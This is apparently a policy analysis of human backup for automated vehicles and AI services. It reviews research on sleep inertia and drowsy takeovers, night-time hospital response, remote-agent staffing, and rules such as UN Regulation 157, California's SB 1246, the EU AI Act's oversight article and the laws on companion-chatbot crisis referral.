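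The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Thomas Mallinson Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2025) records an admission that the family should not have been told to call back the next day. Mallinson would have waited days for treatment even if every service they phoned had answered within seconds, because the delay came from being sent from one service to another.

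## Comparisons of day and night response

Someone who needs help may wait longer at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. because fewer people are on duty, the people on duty are tired, or the person who could help is asleep at home. These causes need different remedies. Extra staff shorten a queue but do not make anyone more alert, and a louder alarm can wake an on-call worker without making them think clearly.

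Low staffing alone can cause delays at night, because a small team has little spare capacity when several requests arrive together. Some local crisis text services close overnight. The effects of tiredness and of waking up are easier to isolate in a laboratory, where one person handles one task without a queue.

### Just after waking

People think and react poorly just after they wake, a state that researchers call sleep inertia. It typically lasts 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, but in some experiments performance took two hours to level off, even after a full night's sleep. Sleep inertia is worse when people wake from deep sleep, after too little sleep, or at the low point of the body clock, which *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* puts between 3 and 5 a.m. for someone who normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.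 All three could apply to an on-call worker whose phone rings at 4 a.m.

Sleep inertia occurs even on an ordinary morning. Santhi, Groeger and colleagues (2013), in *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, tested 11 people before bedtime and repeatedly during the first four hours after they woke. Immediately after waking, participants were less alert and did worse on every task, including tests of attention, memory and addition.

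Car researchers study sleep inertia because Level 4 cars may let drivers nap for part of a journey. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, used brain recordings to confirm that 31 drivers in a simulator were asleep, then woke them to take over. Fifteen seconds after waking, the drivers made more errors than they had when alert. Their lane keeping was very poor for the first 3 minutes, and their speed was unsteady for at least 10 minutes.

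*Resync* (2021) summarises the experiments by Wörle's group as showing that sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds and that 60 seconds should be enough time to take over. But a driver who takes over after 60 seconds may steer poorly within the lane for the next two minutes, so a car that stops assisting at that point has handed over too early.

Drivers take longer if nobody hurries them. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, had nine people nap during 33 simulated drives and let them take over when they felt ready. They took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most, compared with the 10 seconds that a Level 3 car must allow. Like drivers who are awake, they probably chose to take some of that time rather than needing all of it.

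How quickly a woken driver takes over poorly predicts how well they will drive. In *Strategic naps in automated driving* (2025), Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues studied 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before and let them nap for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a reclined simulator seat. The seat then moved upright and a voice told them to take over within 30 seconds. Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep, but their takeover times were clearly longer only after the lightest stage.

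Airlines limit in-flight naps to 40 minutes so that pilots do not reach deep sleep. Tomzig and colleagues argue that this rule would not work in cars, because the length of the nap did not predict sleepiness or driving errors. They recommend that cars monitor how deeply the driver has slept.

Heart rate would be a misleading measure of how alert a driver is after waking. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) analysed the same drives and found that people woken from deeper sleep had faster heartbeats, while their brain activity still partly resembled sleep. They suspect that the sudden demand to drive caused stress. A monitoring system could register that stress as alertness.

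Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, the first officer returned within a minute of waking. The incident that followed injured seven passengers, and the official report identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

Few remote agents or crisis counsellors sleep on duty, so these results apply mainly to reserves on call at home and to friends whom ChatGPT users have named as their Trusted Contact. The simulator times don't include the time someone at home needs to hear the phone, get up and perhaps log in, because the drivers were already in their seats with the alarm beside them. On the other hand, most of the drivers were short of sleep, which would make their sleep inertia worse than a well-rested person's.

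A service that relies on on-call staff should therefore allow time for them to wake up fully. In the earlier example of a helpline whose calls doubled, 30 callers were waiting by the time the reserves had logged on. If the reserves wait another 15 minutes until they are alert, the backlog grows to 45. Starting immediately would keep the queue shorter, but the first few callers might get a counsellor who is not yet thinking clearly.

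### Awake but tired

Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, a broader exhaustion that can come from hard mental work or from long, monotonous monitoring. A night worker may be drowsy because of the hour and also fatigued after hours in which nothing has happened.

Drowsy drivers can take over quickly and still drive worse. *Drowsiness in conditional automation* (Goncalves, Happee and Bengler, 2016) tested 31 people in a simulator. Sixteen received a takeover request after 3 minutes. The other 15 went without coffee beforehand and watched an empty, featureless motorway until they reported feeling drowsy, which took about 13 minutes on average. Each driver then had 5 seconds to avoid an obstacle.

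The drowsy drivers responded in 1.87 seconds on average and the others in 1.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody crashed, but the drowsy drivers steered much more sharply, with about twice the sideways acceleration. Drowsiness may not be the only reason, because they had also gone longer without touching the wheel.

Eye tracking showed no clear difference between the groups in how often drivers blinked or how long their eyes were closed. A car that relied on those signs might have classified the drowsy drivers as fit to take over.

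*Tiredness and level 3*, published in 2017 by UDV, the accident research department of the German insurers' association, describes a larger experiment with 60 drivers. Half had slept just under five hours and came to the simulator between 8 p.m. and midnight. The others had slept nearly eight hours and came during the day. Within each group, half drove manually and half used a Level 3 system and had no other task.

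When heavy rain began, the automated car requested a takeover, and the vehicle ahead braked sharply 5 seconds later. Ninety percent of the tired drivers switched off the automation within 6 to 7 seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent to check the mirror and speedometer. At the experiment's speed of 120 km/h, a car covers 400 to 500 metres in that time. The tired drivers still dealt with the braking vehicle about as well as manual drivers did.

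Drivers became tired sooner with automation than when driving manually. Half of the short-sleeping drivers reached a moderate level of tiredness after about 20 minutes with automation, compared with about 40 minutes when driving manually. Among those who had slept normally, half reached that level after about 35 minutes with automation, while the manual drivers showed few signs of tiredness even after an hour. The experiment cannot separate the effects of lack of sleep and time of day, because the short sleepers were also the ones who drove in the evening.

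Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, found a similar effect in people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules and slept about six hours a night. Each of the 59 participants drove a simulator for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving one for the same time, in random order. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which occur as people start to fall asleep. After each drive, participants took a five-minute reaction test, in which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

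| Group | Slow eye movements, driving | Slow eye movements, supervising | Lapses after driving | Lapses after supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 5.0 | 14.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Second group | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third group, with music | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

People who listened to music of their choice still became sleepier while supervising, but did not have significantly more lapses afterwards. A different group of people drove in silence, so music may not fully explain the result.

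Companies try hard to remove distractions from remote assistance centres. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, Aurora limits irrelevant conversation, and May Mobility blocks video and general web browsing. These rules seem sensible when requests are frequent, but on a quiet night they could leave agents with the kind of monotony that made drivers sleepy. UDV suggests giving drivers a secondary task that the car controls, and something similar might work for agents if the software removed it as soon as a request arrived.

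Findings about drivers apply only partly to remote agents, who can take breaks and may have a supervisor who notices them nodding off. But none of these driving experiments took place in the early hours of the morning, and an agent at 4 a.m. may well be sleepier than a driver at 10 p.m.

Darkness can also delay a response, even when the person is alert. In the simulator experiment in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, dark surroundings affected how drivers first detected hazards, especially pedestrians approaching from the left, but not how they responded after that. The experiment did not take place at night, which helps to separate the effect of poor light from that of tiredness. A remote agent who relies on a car's cameras might also have difficulty detecting hazards in the dark.

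### What happens in hospitals

Hospital records cover real emergencies at all hours, but they make it hard to separate the causes of any difference between day and night. At night, a hospital may have fewer and more tired staff, and specialists may have to come from home. Patients may also be sicker, or nurses may find them later. Researchers often study cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping, because a delay of minutes can affect the outcome and hospitals record what happened.

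*Disparities in Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Time of Day* covers a single hospital. After adjustment for factors such as heart failure, mechanical ventilation and type of department, the odds of death were 1.75 times as high in the afternoon and at night as in the morning, and 2.03 times as high at weekends as on weekdays. If 70% of morning patients died, for example, the first ratio would mean that about 80% died later in the day.

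Slow responses do not seem to explain that gap. The analysis also included the time until staff started resuscitation, called the emergency team and saw it arrive, but none of these had a statistically clear effect. If these delays had been the main cause, allowing for them should have removed most of the difference. The study recommends better staffing outside normal hours so that staff notice arrests sooner. This is plausible, but the study did not compare well-staffed nights with poorly staffed ones, and some of the difference may come from illness that the records did not capture.

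Late discovery is easier to see outside hospitals. *Outcomes and modifiable resuscitative characteristics amongst pan-Asian out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* analysed 55,881 cases from twelve sites between 2009 and 2012. The average response time was 6.6 minutes at night and 6.5 by day, but somebody witnessed 40.2% of the arrests at night, compared with 43.1% by day.

When nobody sees a person collapse, help may come much later than the response time suggests, because response time doesn't include the delay before somebody calls. Night patients were also slightly more likely to have a heart rhythm that an electric shock cannot correct. This could be another sign that they were found late, since a treatable rhythm can deteriorate into an untreatable one. A helpline's records would similarly leave out the delay caused by a chatbot missing signs of suicidal thinking.

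Night patients are not always sicker than day patients. *The Prognosis of Cardiac Origin and Noncardiac Origin in-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* compared 331 patients whose hearts stopped during the day or evening with 213 whose hearts stopped at night. Their average ages were 67.1 and 68.1, and their scores for long-term illness were 4.5 and 4.8. These differences could be due to chance. But such scores are a poor measure of how ill a patient was in the hour before the arrest.

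*Quality of Post Arrest Care Does Not Differ by Time of Day* followed about 1,050 patients admitted to a specialised centre after a cardiac arrest elsewhere. Twelve months later, 49% of those admitted by day were alive, compared with 48% of those admitted at night. Adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, heart rhythm and where the arrest happened hardly changed the result.

This study is encouraging evidence that care at night can be as good as care by day. However, its "night" began at 4 p.m., so many of the night patients arrived when staff were probably not very tired. The results also do not rule out a moderate difference, with the odds of survival anywhere from 24% lower to 31% higher.

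The work doesn't necessarily shrink overnight, either. In *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, observers spent 20 hours in an intensive care unit by day and 20 at night. They counted 230 alarms from all equipment by day and 196 at night, but there were fewer patients at night, so the number per patient was slightly higher. *Monitor alarms in the Emergency Department are frequent and unequally distributed* found that 37.9% of alarms in an emergency department came at night and 33.8% during the day, although these shares depend on how many hours count as night. These results suggest that managers should count night-time requests before they cut the night shift, though neither result measures how quickly anyone responded.

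A taxi company cannot use hospital death rates to estimate how many seconds slower its remote agents are at night. Doctors and nurses must physically reach a patient and perform difficult procedures, while a remote agent looks at a screen and answers a question. The hospital comparison is more useful as a guide to what to measure: a service that compares its day and night response times should also check whether it noticed problems as quickly at night and whether the help was as good.

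### Long shifts and distant time zones

Aurora covers the night with 12-hour shifts. Interiano writes in the letter that its remote specialists work either day or night shifts, with four days on and three off, then three on and four off, which averages 42 hours a week. The days off rotate, but Interiano does not mention people switching between day and night shifts.

Specialists leave their workstations completely during breaks, and they can report fatigue or take time off for it without punishment. These precautions are sensible, but they rely partly on people recognising their own fatigue. They also require someone else to be available to take over, which is harder to arrange on a small night team.

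With longer shifts, there are fewer changeovers at which a team might lose track of an unresolved problem. But a 12-hour night shift almost certainly includes the hours from 3 to 5 a.m., and the specialist may have to stay at work for several hours afterwards. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, a small Polish study, suggests that nurses on 12-hour shifts suffer more from alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alarms because they hear so many.

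The evidence on shift length is inconsistent, though. The Polish study also cites research in which Lithuanian nurses on 12-hour day shifts were more mentally fatigued than those on 24-hour shifts. Differences in their work or in who chose each shift might explain this result. Neither finding is a direct test of Aurora's schedule, since its specialists deal with requests from lorries, not constant hospital alarms.

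Moving night work to a country where it is daytime avoids the conflict with the body clock. When it is 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Arizona, it is noon to 9 p.m. in the Philippines, so an agent there could cover the whole American night without missing any sleep. In its letter, Waymo lists typical shifts of 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., but does not say where each applies. It also does not give the time difference as a reason for using agents in the Philippines.

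The case for this arrangement is based on sleep research and seems fairly strong for simple requests. It is weaker where local knowledge matters, such as which clinic is open or how a particular city's police close a road. Someone on Waymo's senior US-based team also still has to be awake overnight in case a car crashes.

Waymo could test how well its own arrangement works, because it already tracks how requests vary by time of day and measures each agent's accuracy and handling time. Comparing the same type of request at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., separately for each centre, would show whether agents slow down or make more mistakes at night. The comparison would also need to include how long each request waited before an agent opened it, in order to detect a staffing problem.

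## What written guarantees of human backup require

Several of the laws described here require companies to have a person available, and a few also limit how long that person may take to respond. A company can meet the first requirement by employing a qualified operator around the clock and still leave a firefighter on hold for most of an hour. None of these laws requires Waymo to compare its agents' answers at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m.

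Written guarantees of human backup differ in whether they set a response time, set a staffing level, cover spikes in demand, and require the system to enter a safe state if no one responds.

### Ten seconds for a driver

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars, places its time requirement on the car because regulators can't order drivers to turn their attention back to the road faster. After a takeover request, the car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself, unless it has a severe fault.

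A driver who needs 11.6 seconds, like the slowest in Pipkorn's track experiments, would find the car already braking but could still take over. If nobody responds at all, a car at 95 km/h covers about 264 metres in the 10 seconds, then about 87 more as it brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre. In total, the car takes about 17 seconds and 350 metres to stop, and it may well stop in a motorway lane.

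The 10 seconds do not apply to a hazard that appears 3 seconds ahead. The introduction to the regulation, reproduced by the car industry data service MarkLines, makes the system responsible for managing all situations, including failures, while it is active. It also requires the car's screens to stop showing films or email as soon as the car issues the takeover request. This should help a driver who is watching the dashboard, but the car cannot do the same to a phone in the driver's hand.

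### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two texts with rules that also cover cars with no driver to hand back to. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, but one of the texts, Regulation 185, will take much longer. Under it, countries recognise each other's approvals of a car model. It becomes law only if no more than a fifth of participating countries object within six months. The United Nations (2026) started that period on 30 July, so it runs until the end of January 2027.

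The other text is a global technical regulation, which countries apply by writing it into their own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a country may adopt all or part of the regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot.

Both texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, reproduces the session report that describes this approach. A manufacturer therefore has to justify how its handovers work, and the value of that justification depends largely on how closely someone checks it.

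The requirements for checking drivers leave manufacturers room for interpretation. The system must verify that the driver is ready before handing over control, and if the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. One sign of readiness is where the driver has looked. Under a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the relevant area includes the mirrors, windows, windscreen and instrument display, and a glance at one zone may be enough in some situations. In Gothenburg, most drivers looked down at the display just after the request, and about 5% took control without having looked at the road. Some of those drivers could pass the check if a manufacturer accepted a glance at the display alone.

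The working group also discussed how many people a manufacturer should test. The European Commission proposed guidance that participants should represent likely users, not only engineers, and encouraged manufacturers to explain their sample sizes. But another Commission proposal removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on testing fallback responses. Sample size matters because a test with 30 drivers can easily include none of the slowest 5%.

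The rules cover remote staff in much less detail. The working group listed remote assistance among the topics that the original versions do not address. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a complaint that Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. Later draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were not meant to differ, and calls this a developing area. A manufacturer may still have to discuss its remote staff in a safety case, but the rules appear to set no deadline for those staff to respond.

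*Automated road transport systems* (2024), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, advises that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, that intervention must be part of its safety demonstration. The company would have to show that the help works in the driving situations the vehicle may meet. A company could avoid this requirement by arguing, as Aurora and Zoox do, that its vehicles stay safe even if no one answers their requests for help.

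Draft guidance on the UN rules had suggested that one type of system could meet a lower standard when it stops. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting this so that all cars must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not they have a driver to fall back on. Aiming to stop in a safe location is a weaker requirement than reaching one, but that may be unavoidable for a car that has just lost a sensor.

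### Thirty seconds for first responders

California sets a deadline for human backup, but only for calls from first responders. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on 28 April that require companies to respond to these calls within 30 seconds. AB 1777, a law passed in 2024, made the same limit binding from July 2026. The limit applies to a dedicated telephone line and a two-way voice link in each car, although heavy lorries do not need the voice link.

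The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars themselves. A robotaxi could wait ten minutes for an agent's help with a dark traffic light without breaking the rule, as long as someone answered any call from a police officer within 30 seconds.

The statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires the person who picks up to have "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on public roads. With hundreds of cars, that can hardly mean a detailed picture of each one. An operator may need more than 30 seconds just to find the right car and understand what is around it, and the rule sets no deadline for moving the car.

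Even so, the rule is strict because it covers every call, whereas NHS 111's standard for long waits covers 95% of answered callers. No team can guarantee an answer within 30 seconds every time if calls arrive at random, but a company could come close at little cost. During the San Francisco blackout, the city's dispatchers spent 156 minutes on calls to Waymo over five hours, enough to keep one operator busy about half the time. By the Erlang C formula, three operators who did nothing else would have left about one call in 75 waiting more than 30 seconds, and four would have left about one in 700. Calls cluster in an emergency, and other people were phoning too, so more calls would have waited that long. But the team needed would still be small compared with the one needed to advise every car.

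The April rules also give the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) better ways to respond to an overload. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's robotaxis blocked streets in 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller operating area, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Any of these would reduce the number of requests that reach remote staff.

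To use those powers well, the DMV needs to know about long waits, but the rules don't require companies to report all of them. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether several of their cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes, gets advice and drives away does not count. More than 96% of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout ended with the car driving on, so most of them would be missing from these reports.

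### What survived in SB 1246

State senator Dave Cortese's early draft of SB 1246 required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician at the scene within 10 minutes, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). The May version required one remote worker for every five robotaxis. Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 22 June, recommended removing the ratio, and the legislature did.

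The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its duties start on 1 July 2028. The final text contains no ratio, although the summary above it on GovBuddy still lists one to three.

Instead of the ratio, the law requires companies to staff and assign remote workers so that they can "immediately respond" to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested. It does not define "immediately". If a request from the car itself counts, this is the strictest duty in any of these rules, because even a well-staffed team sometimes has requests waiting. Companies will presumably argue for a looser reading.

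The duty no longer applies when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the cars off. This is fair to the company, which can't advise cars it has lost contact with, but people on the street must then depend on technicians and on what the car does by itself.

To handle spikes in remote sessions, companies must secure enough communications capacity for the largest number they expect at once, which they estimate themselves. This requirement covers network connections rather than staff, and bandwidth for 500 simultaneous sessions is of little use if only 70 people are available to handle them.

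A separate provision covers "fleetwide" failures, in which a shared system immobilises a substantial number of a company's cars in one area. The company must immediately tell local authorities where the cars are and send technicians to any it cannot recover remotely. An earlier draft would have covered any event that might affect multiple cars. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246* (2026) that this could overload emergency officials with notices about minor incidents.

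A technician must also set out immediately when an emergency official asks for one. The DMV has until July 2028 to write guidelines on how soon technicians should arrive, and has to consider whether a company can handle several incidents at once. The 10-minute limit is gone, and a city can instead seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

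The 30-minute clock could start late, because an official on hold has not yet been able to request anyone. A wait like the 53-minute call during the blackout might not count towards it. The limit on clearing the street therefore means little unless calls are answered within their own limit.

Cities can sue over technicians and long obstructions, but the new penalties do not cover slow answers from remote staff. The main sanction for those is that the DMV can refuse to renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies. The published statistics will cover technicians' response times and companies' handling of emergencies and obstructions. An earlier requirement to keep data on how companies staff and assign their remote workers was dropped.

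The law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The legislature found that anyone who gives a car remote input needs to be in the US because of network delay, but the binding section doesn't cover remote assistants. Leaving them out is sensible, because the delay matters mainly for remote driving.

Rules about who may help can delay that help. The bill as amended on 15 June required outside firms that supplied technicians to employ at least 50 of them. The Committee on Communications and Conveyance pointed out that a smaller tow company might be closer to the stranded car. The final law allows for towing firms that already have arrangements with public agencies.

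### Oversight and referral laws for other AI systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about having a capable human overseer. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

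Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include software that sorts emergency calls or triages emergency patients. Article 14 sets no deadline for a clinician to review a case and no minimum number of clinicians. It requires a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires a way to halt a system in a safe state, but a person has to use it, so it offers no protection when nobody is watching.

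Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed delaying it until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as emergency-call software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is now in force, according to a headline listed alongside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the proposed dates, the first of these duties is still a year away. Cars follow separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 14 does not directly govern their takeover requests.

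Laws on companion chatbots require even less of the human backup. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicidal content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

A company can meet the referral duty by displaying a crisis line's number. Neither law requires the company to check that anyone answers, pay for extra counsellors or warn the crisis line before changing how often the number appears. From July 2027, California operators must report how many referrals they made in the previous year. These counts will help show how much demand chatbots might create, but they will not distinguish a user who gives up after 12 minutes in a text queue from one who reaches a counsellor.

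Privacy is one reason to require only a referral, and another is that a chatbot company cannot control an independent helpline's staffing. But this means the law treats the handover as complete before any human knows about it. The 988 network's overflow limits do not solve this problem, because they only move a contact to another queue.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Response time | Staffing level | Demand spike | Safe state if nobody comes |
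|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, in force | Car waits at least 10 s before it starts to stop | One driver in the seat | No queue, since each car has its own driver | Yes, a controlled stop, possibly in the lane |
| UN rules of June 2026, Regulation 185 not yet in force | Largely left to the manufacturer's safety case | No ratio | Remote assistance mostly left for later versions | Yes, a mitigated risk condition |
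| California's April 2026 rules and AB 1777 | 30 s for first responders, no limit for cars' requests | Enough to meet the 30 s limit | No exemption, but no required test of capacity | Manufacturer must describe how the car reaches one |
| California's SB 1246, from July 2028 | "Immediately" for remote staff, penalties after 30 minutes' obstruction | Enough to respond immediately, no ratio | Network capacity for the expected peak, notice of fleetwide failures | Nothing new that works without a person |
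| EU AI Act, Article 14, delayed | None | Capable overseers, two for some biometric matches | None | A stop function that a person must use |
| Chatbot laws in California and New York, in force | None for the crisis line | None | None | None after the referral |

Firm response times would matter most in triage and crisis referral, where an automated system cannot safely stop while it waits for a human. The laws covering these two uses are the ones that set no response times.

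### Fixed ratios or performance targets

Senator Dave Cortese argued that emergency crews cannot wait for understaffed remote operators who are each responsible for dozens of vehicles. In his office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, he said crews need a direct line to someone who can act, "not a corporate voicemail". His office also cited a driverless car stranded near a grass fire at Redwood City in August 2025, which a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to reach and move. That case supports better access for people on the scene more than a required ratio of operators to vehicles.

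The bill's sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU, relied heavily on the San Francisco blackout in arguing for the bill. Because driverless cars replace human drivers, the union also wanted the new remote jobs to be in the United States. This is a legitimate political goal, but it does little to establish how many workers safety requires.

The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, objected that the ratio ignored how often cars request help and treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, despite their very different jobs. The industry association wanted to see how the 30-second rule worked first. The Transportation Committee added that cars will improve, so a ratio based on today's fleet would soon be out of date, and that Los Angeles traffic makes a fixed arrival time for technicians unrealistic.

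The committee concluded that research suggested a ratio of one to five for remote assistants, citing Bogg and Birrell's finding that people supervise five to seven cars best. But that experiment tested continuous monitoring, so it doesn't support one to five for staff who only answer requests. It also doesn't show that a higher ratio would be safe.

Opponents' best argument against a fixed staffing ratio is that it ignores offered load, the amount of work that the cars' requests create. Two companies with 300 cars each would need the same 100 workers under a one-to-three ratio, even if one company's cars asked for help ten times as often. On a quiet night, most of those workers would have nothing to do, which makes people sleepy. A company could also meet the ratio with only a handful of staff who could deal with a crash.

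A better argument for a required ratio than the ones supporters mostly used is that it ties staffing to the number of cars that could ask for help at once, rather than to an ordinary month's load. Suppose all 829 cars that entered the blackout area had been there together, and each question took an agent 30 seconds. Waymo's usual 70 agents, with no other work, could have answered each car about once every 6 minutes. A one-to-five ratio would have meant 166 agents and an answer every 2.5 minutes, and one to three would have cut that to about 1.5. Either ratio might have prevented many of the long stops, but Waymo would have had to pay a lot of people to wait for a rare event. Its software fix, which lets cars pass dark signals without asking, was surely cheaper, but it works only for the kind of emergency that has already happened.

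An inspector can also count staff before anything goes wrong, but can detect a missed response time only after somebody has waited. Setting a response-time target doesn't provide the staff to meet it. In 2024/25, only 2 of 19 NHS 111 providers met their standard for average time to answer.

Someone outside the company also needs to check that it meets performance rules. Consumer Reports (2026) supported the draft UN rules' comparison with a competent and careful human driver but asked how anyone would measure it. It warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a manufacturer's unreviewed statement about itself. It wanted incident reports to record the miles driven and whether the car had requested a takeover or used remote assistance, so regulators could calculate rates.

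The legislature was probably right to drop the ratio, but "immediately" is a poor replacement because nobody can measure it. A better rule would state how many simultaneous requests a company must be able to handle, in proportion to its fleet, and how quickly it must answer 99% of them. The DMV could test this without waiting for another blackout by having a few hundred parked cars send requests at once at 4 a.m. on a Sunday.
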